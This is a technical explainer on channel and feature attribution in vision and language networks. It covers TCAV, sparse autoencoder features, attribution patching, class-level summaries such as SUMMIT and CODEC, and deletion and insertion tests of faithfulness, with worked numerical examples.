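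Without a nonlinearity applied to each channel separately, the next layer's weights could absorb any rotation of the channels, and the network would compute the same function. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for axes that the network's design singles out, and gives the neurons of convolutional networks as an example.

Reordering the channels of a ReLU network, along with their weights, doesn't change its output. Neither does multiplying a channel by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Both changes also preserve each channel's contribution. In the case of rescaling, this is because doubling a channel's activation halves its gradient. A ranking by activation or gradient alone depends on this arbitrary scale.

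The axes a computer uses to store activations have no special role. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested a network whose activation function acted along different axes. After training, the activations lined up with the activation function's axes.

Trained networks also rely on these axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) applied a random rotation inside a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Retraining could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell considerably.

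It is less clear whether separately trained networks learn the same channels. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that copies of ResNet-20 trained from different random starting weights matched better along their own axes than along rotated ones. But the study with the random rotation argued against a shared set of neurons because it found so much variation between networks. These results can both be true, since a match can be better than chance and still be poor.

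Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that if two ReLU networks agree up to a linear map at two successive layers, every axis the task uses must also match, apart from order and scale. The theorem covers only as many axes as the task requires. If a task needed 100 of a layer's 528 channels, the theorem would cover 19 per cent of them.

The directions that favour each class may be more similar across networks. Murphy and Brostow averaged gradients over many video clips to get one direction for each action a video classifier recognises. They rotated these directions into another classifier's activation space and added them to its activations. The second classifier predicted the intended action for 48 to 68 per cent of clips, depending on the types of network, compared with at most 0.2 per cent when they fitted the rotation to shuffled actions. A rotation can mix channels,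 so this result doesn't imply that the channels match.

### Groups of channels and positions

A ReLU gives a network a reason to use its channel axes, but not a reason to give every channel one clear meaning. Olah and colleagues, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, therefore combined channels that fire together into a few groups for each photograph. They arranged the activations in a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, then used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate it:

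a(p,k) ≈ Σ_r m_r(p) · h_r(k).

Here m_r is the map of group r over the positions, h_r is its mixture of channels, and neither contains negative numbers. The group's contribution is the sum of its activations multiplied by the gradients,

C_r = Σ_p Σ_k m_r(p) · h_r(k) · g(p,k).

In the earlier example with four channels, suppose a "dog head" group contains 3 units of ear and 2 of snout at each of positions 1 and 2, and nothing elsewhere. Its contribution is 3 × (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 × (1 + 1) = 7. The layer's total is 3, so the activations outside the group contribute −4, all from the whisker channel. This remainder needs its own entry because a display with only the group would hide the main evidence against the class.

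Which table to factorise depends on the purpose. Factorising activations summarises what the network detected, factorising gradients summarises what would change its answer, and factorising contributions summarises what produced its answer. If a grass channel fires all over a photograph but has no effect on the Labrador logit, it could dominate a group made from activations but would be absent from groups made from contributions.

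Olah and colleagues factorised activations, which are never negative after a ReLU. They found that non-negative factors approximated the activations less efficiently but gave groups that seemed more independent and meaningful. Gradients and contributions can be negative, so they need a different factorisation or separate tables for positive and negative values.

The groups describe a single photograph and have to be found again for each new one. Group 2 for one dog may have no counterpart for the next, so the contributions of groups cannot simply be averaged over a dataset. Groups in different layers may not fit together either. To reduce this problem, Olah and colleagues divided each lower-layer activation among the later groups in proportion to the size of its contribution to each, then factorised the result. They weren't confident that this was the best approach.

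### Directions for concepts that people choose

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user choose the concept. Their method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", it takes these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. Some of the experiments used only 30 pictures of a concept.
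2. Run the network on both sets and train a linear classifier to separate their activations in the chosen layer.
3. Take the direction v at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.
4. For each zebra photograph, compute g·v, the rate at which the zebra logit rises as the activations move in this direction.
5. Report the fraction of zebra photographs for which the rate is positive.

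Even a meaningless set of pictures gives some direction, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random pictures. They accept the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In tests on GoogLeNet and Inception-v3, red mattered for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled".

Like Grad-CAM's weights, TCAV's rates measure sensitivity rather than contribution, so a photograph of a white horse could have a positive rate for stripes even though the horse has none. The final score also ignores the size of each rate, so 0.01 counts as much as 10.

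Computing a concept's contribution requires two directions. The first is used to read the concept's strength from the activations, and the second describes how the activations change as the concept becomes stronger. The contribution is the strength multiplied by the gradient along the second direction. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learns such pairs for vision networks and lists each concept's contribution to the class logit.

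The contributions of hand-picked concepts do not have to add up to the layer's total. The directions for brown hair and black hair, for example, are likely to overlap, so adding their contributions would count some evidence twice. Concepts that nobody thought to test would be missing. TCAV handles overlap by training a classifier to separate one concept from the other, which shows which one counts more towards a class.

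In a convolutional layer, TCAV's classifier gives every neuron its own weight, so the same channel can have different weights at different positions. If the stripes are always in the middle of the example pictures, the direction may partly represent "stripes in the middle".

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns a large collection of directions, called features, without being given any concepts. It learns to rebuild a layer's activations from these features, using only a few for each input. One set of public autoencoders for the small language model Pythia-70M has 32,768 features and uses at most 16 at a time, according to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026).

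Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activation vector x as

x = Σ_i f_i·v_i + b + ε,

where f_i is the strength of feature i, v_i is its direction, b is a constant and ε is the reconstruction error, the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Multiplying both sides by the gradient gives

g·x = Σ_i f_i·(g·v_i) + g·b + g·ε.

The left side is the total that channel attribution divides among channels. On the right, each feature contributes its strength multiplied by the gradient along its direction, and the constant and the error each contribute a share. In a convolutional layer, the same calculation runs at every position, and each feature's score is the sum of its results.

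The error can matter more than its size suggests. In the two-channel example, suppose an autoencoder finds two active features and has no constant.

| Part | Share of the activations | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A, with strength 2 and direction (0.8, 0.6) | (1.6, 1.2) | 0.4 |
| Feature B, with strength 1 and direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.6 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 2 |

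The error accounts for 2 per cent of the squared length of the activation vector but 30 per cent of the contribution. Standard training makes the error small without regard to how later layers use it.

Real autoencoders leave larger errors than this. Marks and colleagues report errors of 1 to 15 per cent of the variance for theirs, and Li measured 6 to 22 per cent in six public pairs of autoencoders for small language models. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors from the main stream of activations, the language model did much worse on their task. They therefore treat each error as a unit with its own score. A reader can't tell what the error represents, but can see from its score how much of the answer the features fail to explain.

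The feature formula is still a linear estimate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating high scores as a shortlist to check by ablation. Li found a further problem with using features in one layer to explain features in the next. Many autoencoders keep only the k most active features, so a small change can replace one selected feature with another. Setting a single feature to zero changed the next layer's selection in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of autoencoders.

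A linear estimate that keeps the old selection misses these jumps. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, its median error was 74 per cent of the size of the true change. Adding the predicted changes and then selecting again reduced the error to 12 per cent. But when Li put these improved predictions back into the language model, they predicted the change in its output less accurately than the old estimate did, even though they matched the autoencoder better.

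### Comparing two inputs

Attribution patching applies the same linear estimate to the difference between two inputs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it as a fast approximation to activation patching, in which researchers copy one activation from a first run of a model into a second run and measure how the output changes. If a′ is the activation in the second run and g′ its gradient there, the estimated effect of copying a is

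(a − a′) · g′.

This is gradient times the difference from a baseline, with the second input as the baseline. For a classifier, the inputs might be a photograph of a dog and the same photograph with the ears painted over. If an ear channel has an activation of 4 in the first and 1 in the second, with a gradient of 0.5, its attribution is 1.5. Channels that respond to the grass behind the dog get little or no attribution, because the grass is the same in both.

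The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many activations it scores. Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces of a model and poor for large ones, such as all the activations at one point in the network. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most sparse features and errors, but its estimates were too low in the earliest layers. Integrated gradients with ten steps gave better results there.

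### What corresponds to a channel in a transformer

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. The tokens are words or parts of words in a language model, and patches of the image in a vision transformer. Cutting a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid of tokens, the same size as the grid in inception4d.

The tokens' numbers form the residual stream, which runs through the entire network. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its results back in two steps. Attention first moves information between tokens, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The MLP expands the token's numbers into a longer list of hidden neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and converts the result back to the stream's format.

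These hidden neurons are the closest counterpart to channels. The same weights compute them at every token, and the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives them a privileged basis. No such function acts on the individual entries of the residual stream, which is why *Toy Models of Superposition* says the stream has no privileged basis.

The hidden neurons of one MLP can't account for the whole output, because the residual stream carries information around them, much like the direct connection in ResNet-50. Dividing up the whole output at one depth requires the entire stream, but its individual entries are poor units of attribution. Researchers therefore either learn sparse features for the stream or trace neurons through many layers.

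Adding a neuron's contributions over all tokens is also less natural than adding a channel's contributions over positions. A floppy ear is much the same evidence wherever it appears in a photograph. But in "The secretaries near the cars", only the first of the two plural nouns determines whether the next word should be "have" or "has". A sum would mix evidence from words with different roles in the sentence.

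Arora and colleagues therefore treat the same neuron at two tokens as two units. In sentences like this one, a neuron that responds to plural subjects scored 0.151 at the subject, 0.037 at the preposition after it and 0.091 at the noun just before the verb. Marks and colleagues also keep the scores for each token separate when all their sentences follow the same template, but add them up across tokens when the sentences have no common structure.

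Summing scores over image tokens makes more sense, since each token starts as a patch of the image. But attention mixes information between patches, so in later layers a token may carry evidence from elsewhere in the image. Some features also respond to particular rows, columns or patches, which a single score doesn't show.

### Sparse features or neurons?

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for sparse features in image models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers (a supervised ViT classifier, CLIP and DINOv2) and labelled 6,600 features by hand. In a blind comparison, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than raw neurons at every layer.

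To explain a classification, one study averaged each feature over the tokens and used attribution patching to score the links between features in neighbouring layers. It then traced the strongest links back from the class. The target was the class logit minus the mean logit over all classes. The study treated reconstruction errors as units alongside the features, and called the selected units a circuit.

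They tested each circuit on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, setting everything outside the circuit to its median value over the dataset. The table gives the share of the original score that the circuits preserved, averaged over circuit sizes. The researchers used their full method, including a correction for noisy gradients, for both the neuron and feature circuits.

| Model | Random features | Neuron circuit | Feature circuit |
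|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 30.2% | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 27.5% | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 27.0% | 32.4% | 82.3% |

The circuits were also easy to interpret. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the early layers relied on features for green, the middle layers on features for round shapes and round fruit, and the later layers on a feature specific to Granny Smiths. For "freight car", one of the main features detected graffiti. Kim, Kim and colleagues removed such misleading features for seven classes. The classifier became better at distinguishing real examples from pictures containing only the misleading object, with its score rising from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

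The neurons in this comparison appear to be entries of the residual stream, which has no special axes. Arora and colleagues showed how much the choice of which activations to treat as neurons can matter in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied subject-verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four sentence templates, they scored units on 300 pairs of sentences, each pair having one singular and one plural subject. They kept the highest-scoring units, set the rest to their mean values and tested the result on 40 new pairs. The target was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

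Earlier work had favoured sparse features. Marks and colleagues, for example, needed fewer than 100 features to explain most of Pythia-70M's performance on this task, but about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons took their neurons from the MLP's output, which is already in the residual stream's format. Using hidden neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP, the single-pass method described earlier, about 200 hidden neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, which closed the gap with sparse features trained on the MLP's output. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

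Arora and colleagues also asked a version of Llama 3.1 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 high-scoring neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters. Strengthening or suppressing a cluster changed the model's top answer for five of the six. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

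The results of Arora and colleagues suggest that the neuron baseline used by Kim, Kim and colleagues was probably too weak. However, Arora and colleagues tested language models, so their results do not show that hidden neurons would match sparse features in a vision transformer. A fairer test would compare the sparse features with the hidden neurons of the same vision transformer.

Channels and hidden neurons are part of the model, so they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Sparse features can be easier to read, but they depend on a second model, and retraining it can change the list of features. Li transferred scores between autoencoders trained from different random starting weights and found that much of the original pattern disappeared when each autoencoder kept only its own selected features. Zhang and colleagues do not count sparse autoencoders as a strict form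 of component attribution, because these autoencoders learn new components instead of scoring the model's own.

Channels are a sensible place to start for GoogLeNet, whose neurons Olah and colleagues describe as unusually meaningful. Sparse features are more useful where the important channels have no clear meaning. If the channel and feature lists both use gradient times activation at the same layer, the contributions of the features, the constant and the error must add up to the same total as those of the channels. If the error has one of the largest shares, the feature list leaves out too much to replace the channel list, even if its entries are easy to read.

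## Summarising contributions over a class or a dataset

A channel's score applies to only one photograph. To find out which detectors a network generally uses for "Labrador retriever", one can score the channels on many photographs and put the results in a matrix with a row for each channel and a column for each photograph. For inception4d and 1,000 photographs, the matrix is 528 by 1,000.

Saliency maps are harder to combine than channel contributions, because the same position may cover an ear in one photograph and sky in the next. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, describe this problem for SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. If the same watermark appeared in different corners, SpRAy would probably put it in several clusters. In a channel matrix, a watermark detector has the same row wherever the watermark appears.

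Hinns and Martens cut each photograph into named segments, such as "mane" or "hooves", and average the saliency map over each segment. They can then combine the averages for segments with the same name across photographs. In a test with watermarks pasted into random corners of zebra photographs, the average saliency was 0.0135 for the watermark segments and 0.0051 for the manes. The method works only if the segmentation model can recognise the relevant feature. A channel matrix needs no list of features in advance, but someone still has to work out what each channel detects.

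### Averages and counts

The simplest summary is the average of each row. Suppose three channels contribute to the dog logit in two photographs as follows.

| Channel | Image 1 | Image 2 | Signed mean | Mean absolute score | Times in the top 1 by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | +3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Channel A had the largest effect on both photographs, but it ranks last by signed mean. Its mean of zero correctly estimates how much the average logit would change without the channel, though it is misleading as a measure of how much the network uses the channel.

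Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) encountered an extreme form of this problem in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. To find unimportant channels they could delete to make networks faster, they scored each channel by gradient times activation, with the training loss as the target. The signed average of this score tends to zero as training finishes, because it is the rate at which scaling the channel up slightly would change the loss, and training has already adjusted the weights until such changes make little difference.

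The average absolute score is informative even when the signed scores average to zero. If a channel's scores follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Molchanov and colleagues found that pruning by absolute change left networks more accurate than pruning by signed change. The signed mean is more useful for contributions to a logit, because training does not force them to average to zero.

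Absolute values discard the direction of the effect, so it is better to average positive and negative contributions separately. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which scores shapes in images, does this. Channel A would get +2 and −2. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) instead averages the contributions of concepts in tissue slides first, then splits the averages by sign. Channel A would appear in neither list because its average is zero.

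*MorphoSHAP* also divides each image's contributions by their total absolute value, so that images with large contributions don't dominate the average. *CAS* (2026), which scores the effects of possible actions on individuals, defines both an average share of this kind and a share of the combined total. Suppose a channel contributes 1 to each of two photographs, and the absolute contributions of all channels total 2 in the first and 20 in the second. The channel's average share is (0.5 + 0.05)/2, or 27.5 per cent, but its share of the combined total is 2/22, or about 9 per cent. The average share shows how prominent the channel typically is in an image, while the share of the combined total shows how much of the total effect it accounts for.

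A mean also mixes how large an effect is with how common it is. A channel that contributes 0.4 to each of 100 photographs has the same mean as one that contributes 40 to a single photograph and nothing to the other 99. Counting how often each channel is in the top k can distinguish the two channels. The class averages of channel masks described earlier are roughly such a count. But a channel that always ranks eleventh gets a top-ten count of zero, however close it is to the tenth. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) recommends plotting the scores for all the examples, so that rare but large effects are visible.

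The average also depends on which images are included. If a watermark channel adds 3 to the logit in 10 of 100 photographs and nothing in the rest, its mean contribution is 0.3 over all the photographs and 3 over the 10 where it fires. Hinns and Martens report both kinds of average for their segments, along with the number of images in which each segment appears.

### Subgroups within a class

Even a careful average can miss a feature that matters for only part of a class. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for such features in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. They worked at the last layer, where a channel's contribution to a class is exactly its average activation times its weight for that class. An earlier method was to rank channels by their mean contribution to each class and inspect the top five. For "hummingbird", those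 five channels showed much the same thing, and none revealed that the network also relied on bird feeders.

Neuhaus and colleagues instead used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the contributions vary most from image to image. Let ψ be the list of channel contributions for one photograph, ψ̄ its average over the class and v_l the direction of component l. The component's contribution to the logit is

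α_l = (Σ_j v_lj) · [(ψ − ψ̄) · v_l],

where the first factor is the sum of the entries of v_l. Adding these contributions to a constant for the class gives the logit exactly. A component can vary a lot and still contribute nothing. For example, if one channel's contribution rises by as much as another's falls, the entries of v_l sum to zero.

One component for "hummingbird" picked out bird feeders, which were visible in 15 per cent of the training photographs. Another picked out a further 15 per cent that showed part of a feeder. To screen all of ImageNet, Neuhaus and colleagues made an optimised image for each of the 128 most variable components of every class. They kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class, and a person inspected these alongside training photographs. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second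 person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

They then collected real photographs that showed only the spurious feature, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird, but that several networks still assigned to the class. Because they chose photographs that the networks misclassified, the collection shows that the mistake happens but not how often. They also removed the positive contributions of the spurious components from the logits. The network then separated real members of a class from these photographs better, with a score of 0.763 instead of 0.630, where 1 is perfect separation. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent.

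Clustering can also find subgroups. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, group the photographs of a class by their channel relevance scores and treat the centre of each cluster as a typical way of recognising the class. For "carton", the most relevant concept in the typical pattern was a grey Chinese watermark. A separate group contained cartons with cats in them, and the network used features of the cats as evidence for "carton".

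A new photograph can be compared with the nearest cluster centre. In one photograph of a flamingo, the water contributed more than usual and the red colour less. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) uses the same approach to flag unusual predictions. Using more clusters describes the class in more detail, but Dreyer and colleagues found that the clusters then changed more when part of the data was left out.

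A channel can contribute to several classes, as the VGG-16 watermark channel did for safes, whistles and mops. Finding this requires comparing the channel's row across classes, because clustering one class at a time won't show it.

### Summit: a graph for each class

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*, built an interactive tool that summarises how GoogLeNet represents each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, it draws what they call an attribution graph, in which the nodes are channels from nine layers and the links show which channels feed which. The procedure uses all 1.2 million training images:

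1. For each image, record the largest activation of every channel.
2. In each layer, go down the list from the strongest channel until the selected channels account for 3 per cent of the total. For each class, count how many images select each channel.
3. For each pair of channels in neighbouring layers, apply the part of the upper channel's filter that reads the lower channel, and take the largest value in the resulting map as the lower channel's influence. For each upper channel, record the five lower channels with the most influence, and count how often each link appears in the class.
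4. Combine the counts with Personalized PageRank, an algorithm that ranks a node highly if it has a high count itself or has strong links with other important nodes. Keep the top channels in each layer until they account for 7.5 per cent of the layer's total.

Hohman and colleagues preferred the 3 per cent rule to a fixed number of channels because it adapts to the image. It selects few channels when one is much stronger than the rest, and more when many are about equally strong. Processing all the classes took less than 24 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors.

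They report findings from their own use of the tool. The graph for "tench", a yellow-brown fish, contained many detectors of fingers, hands and people, and no detectors of fish until the middle layers. Most of the training photographs of tench showed a person holding up the fish. They then looked at "lionfish", which people rarely hold because of its venomous spines, and found no people detectors. Its graph consisted mostly of detectors of textures such as stripes and quills, with a detector of orange fish near the output.

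The counts were also used to compare classes at each layer. The "horsecart" class resembled machines such as harvesters and snowploughs in the early layers, animals such as bison and oxen in the middle, and machines again at the end. Black bears and brown bears shared many channels in the middle layers, but later had separate channels for the colour of the fur and face.

Despite its name, an attribution graph does not measure contributions to the class score. A channel gets a high count if it often fires strongly, even if it has no effect on the class score or lowers it. Hohman and colleagues had to exclude five channels and rebuild all the graphs because these channels had high counts in many classes but detected nothing relevant. One of them responds to the frame of the image. Taking the largest value as the influence also favours links that excite the upper channel over links that suppress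 it, and that value may come from a position where the upper channel didn't fire.

The tench graph is therefore good evidence that hands are common in the training photographs and that GoogLeNet detects them, but it doesn't establish that the hands raise the tench logit. Channel contributions or ablation would test that directly. Hohman and colleagues suggest that relevance scores could replace the activations in their method.

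### CODEC: recurring patterns of contribution

Melander and colleagues use contributions to look for groups of channels that act together across many images, a method they call contribution decomposition, or CODEC. They applied it to ResNet-50 and the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. For each photograph, they used integrated gradients with ten steps to score every neuron's contribution to the highest logit, then summed each channel's scores over positions. This produced a matrix of channels by images for each layer. Computing the scores for 16 layers took 4.1 hours on one graphics processor.

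Scoring every logit would have added a third dimension of 1,000 classes to the matrix. Using only the highest logit avoids this, but the scores in different columns can then refer to different classes. A channel's average across all columns therefore measures how much it supported the classes the network predicted, whether or not those predictions were correct.

To measure how concentrated the scores were, Melander and colleagues used the Hoyer index. For n channels with scores c_k, it is

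(√n − Σ|c_k| / √(Σc_k²)) / (√n − 1).

The index is 0 if all the scores are the same size and 1 if only one channel has a nonzero score. For example, scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give about 0.74. Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer, and their sparsity increased with depth. Part of the difference may come from the sum over positions, since positive and negative contributions can cancel but activations after a ReLU cannot. Changing the target to the difference between the two highest logits gave similar sparsity.

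Contributions also became more varied with depth. Melander and colleagues averaged them by class and counted the principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance. The number rose through the network and was higher for contributions than for activations. A channel's positive and negative effects were strongly correlated in early layers and became less so towards the output.

That last result depends on separating positive and negative contributions before summing over positions, as the main text describes. The formula in the supplement sums first and then splits the total by sign, so opposite contributions would cancel and hide a channel like fur in the worked example. The difference matters most in early layers, where such cancellation is common.

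It also affects the next step, because the analysis of groups uses only positive contributions. Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each image's list of contributions c from a small number of patterns, called modes:

c ≈ Dz.

Each column of D is a mode, which gives every channel a weight of zero or more. The entries of z, called loadings, measure how strongly each mode is present in the image, and a threshold sets the small ones to zero. The autoencoder started with three times as many modes as channels. A mode stays the same from image to image, unlike the groups that matrix factorisation finds for a single photograph, so its loadings can be compared across the dataset.

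On average, the modes explained 85 per cent of the variance in the contributions (R² = 0.85). An autoencoder trained on activations explained 84 per cent, so activations were about as easy to compress. But when Melander and colleagues correlated each mode's loadings with the class labels, they found stronger correlations for contribution modes than for activation modes, especially in the middle layers. Pixel maps for two modes linked to "violin" highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other classes.

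The autoencoder never received the class labels, but the contributions already contain information about the predicted class because they measure effects on that class's logit. At the last layer, for instance, each activation has been multiplied by a weight specific to the predicted class. Some of the stronger correlation with the labels therefore comes from how the contributions are calculated.

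### Using the modes to choose channels for removal

A better test is whether the channels in a mode affect the network's classifications. For the class "black widow", Melander and colleagues took the two modes whose loadings correlated most with the class and removed the channels with the highest weights in them. Removing 2 per cent of the layer's channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but had little effect on other classes. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and almost nothing else.

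They repeated the test across the 1,000 classes, using the mode most correlated with each one. They had to remove fewer channels to destroy the network's ability to recognise a class when they chose the channels from contribution modes instead of activation modes. Removal became much more effective between the sixth and seventh layers they examined. The method also worked for broader categories. By combining all the modes correlated with dogs, they could remove the network's ability to recognise dogs in the late layers while leaving most other classes alone.

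Both sets of modes came from the same kind of autoencoder, so the comparison is good evidence that contributions identify the channels a class depends on better than activations do. But activations are a weak baseline. In the GoogLeNet tests by Dhamdhere and colleagues, they barely predicted the effect of removing a filter, while gradient times activation did far better. To justify its extra computation, CODEC would need to outperform a ranking of channels by gradient times activation, averaged over the class. The autoencoder may add little to such an average in some cases. For example, the pattern of the main panda mode had a correlation of 0.6 with the average contributions for pandas.

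Melander and colleagues also used the same validation set to choose the modes and to test the removals. This gave neither side an advantage, but the effects could be somewhat smaller on new photographs.

Dreyer and colleagues compared several scores in a similar test. They grouped the photographs of 20 ImageNet classes by each score, removed the top channels of the nearest cluster centre one by one, and measured the fall in the class logit. In the ResNet-18 results below, higher numbers mean a larger fall or a sparser list.

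| Score | Effect of removal | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with the ε rule | 14.2 | 36.6 |
| Gradient times activation | 14.2 | 36.6 |
| Mean activation | 13.1 | 12.2 |
| Maximum activation | 12.5 | 4.9 |

The first two scores tie because they are almost the same calculation in a ReLU network. Activations did only slightly worse at choosing channels to remove, perhaps because averaging over similar photographs of one class already picks out channels that are specific to it. The lists based on contributions were much sparser and so easier to read. The advantage of contributions over activations seems to depend on the test, and neither experiment shows that integrated gradients choose better channels than a single gradient.

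### Weaker results on a vision transformer

Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 blocks. They summed contributions over tokens, treating tokens as positions, separately for the residual stream, the hidden neurons of the MLPs and the outputs of the attention heads. Contributions were again sparser than activations, and contribution modes worked better for choosing which units to remove. But the removals were less effective overall than in ResNet-50.

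They worked best in the residual stream. Removing an MLP or all the attention heads of one block lowered performance by only about 10 per cent, because the stream carries information around them. Choosing the right units within them therefore could not make much difference. The tests were also small, with six trials per layer, each using ten classes and ten images per class. Melander and colleagues suggest that summing over tokens may not suit transformers, because their design does not make them treat every part of the image alike.

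In the residual stream, the activation modes correlated more strongly with the classes than the contribution modes did, but they were worse for choosing which units to remove. In the deeper half of the network, removing the units chosen using activation modes hurt other classes more than the intended one. Some of the units most active for a class may therefore have been suppressing it.

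## Testing whether the scores are right

Channel attribution always produces a ranked list, and the icons can make a wrong list look convincing. Nobody knows the true contributions, so the list can't be compared with them. Several checks can expose a wrong list, although it can still pass any one of them: adding up the scores, removing channels, randomising the network's weights, varying the settings and the image, and planting a known cause.

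### Do the scores add up?

Integrated gradients, conductance, DeepLIFT and Shapley values are complete, so the scores of all the channels in a layer should add up to the target's change from the baseline. If they don't, there may have been too few integration steps, the software may have used a different baseline from the one intended, or the layer may not carry everything the target depends on.

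Gradient times activation contributions don't generally add up to the change in the logit when every channel is set to zero, but comparing the two is still useful. Suppose the logit falls from 12 to 2, but the contributions add up to 25 instead of 10. The layers above must then be far from linear, which makes the individual scores doubtful too.

A correct total is little evidence that the individual scores are right, since dividing it equally among all 528 channels would give the same total. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, describe a real case from the language model GPT-2. They scored the words in each sentence with AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, then zeroed the words one by one, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. They counted a ranking as faithful if the probability of the predicted word fell faster when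 they started with the most relevant, so random rankings pass about half the time.

AttnLRP's rankings were faithful for 6 per cent of sentences when the target was the raw logit, which is around −100 in GPT-2, and for 99 per cent when the target was the logit minus its average over the vocabulary. LRP's scores add up to the target in both cases, but the scores for the raw logit mostly accounted for an offset that softmax cancels.

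### Removing and restoring channels

A deletion curve shows how the target changes as channels are removed in order of their scores. If the ranking is good, the curve drops quickly. In an example with invented numbers, five channels contribute to a Labrador logit of 8. Their contributions add exactly, and the logit is 0 without them.

| Channel | Contribution | Rank by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ear | 4 | 3 |
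| Snout | 3 | 4 |
| Eye | 2 | 5 |
| Fur | 0 | 1 |
| Whisker | −1 | 2 |

The next table gives the logit after each removal. The area is the average height of the curve, so lower is better.

| Order of removal | 0 removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution | 8 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | **1.4** |
| Random (average of all orders) | 8 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 | **4.0** |
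| By activation | 8 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 | **5.6** |

Ranking channels by activation does worse than chance here because the two most active channels are fur, which has no effect on the class score, and whisker, which lowers it.

An insertion curve starts with no channels and restores the highest-scoring ones first, so a larger area is better. In the example it runs 0, 4, 7, 9, 9, 8, with an area of 6.6. The top three channels alone give a logit of 9, compared with 8 for the intact layer, because whisker, which lowers the logit by 1, is missing. When contributions add exactly, the insertion and deletion areas sum to the original logit (here 8, with a baseline of 0), so the second curve gives no new information.

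In real networks, the insertion and deletion curves can disagree. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tested two versions of Grad-CAM on 200 photographs of diseased leaves by removing and restoring pixels. Both beat a random order on insertion, with areas of 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902. Both did worse than random on deletion, where a lower area is better, with 0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225. The leaves filled most of the frame and showed signs of disease all over, so the network could identify the disease from the highlighted region alone or from the rest of the leaf. Redundant channels can produce the same pattern.

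A deletion area means little unless it is compared with the area for a random order. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.486 on a ResNet that classifies defects in silicon wafers. Lower is better, so this was only slightly better than the 0.498 for a random order. On a DenseNet, Grad-CAM did worse than a random order, at 0.544 against 0.508.

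When a test removes selected channels, the control should remove the same number at random. In a pixel insertion test, the restored pixels may produce the right class through different channels from those the network used on the full photograph. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) investigated this by removing the channels that supported the original classification and repeating the insertion test on 3,000 ImageNet images. Grad-CAM's score fell to 39 per cent of its original value on VGG16 and 43 per cent on ResNet-50, while removing equally large random sets left about 99.5 per cent. One method, unconstrained EQO, kept 79 per cent of its score without the supporting channels, so its good result depended largely on other channels.

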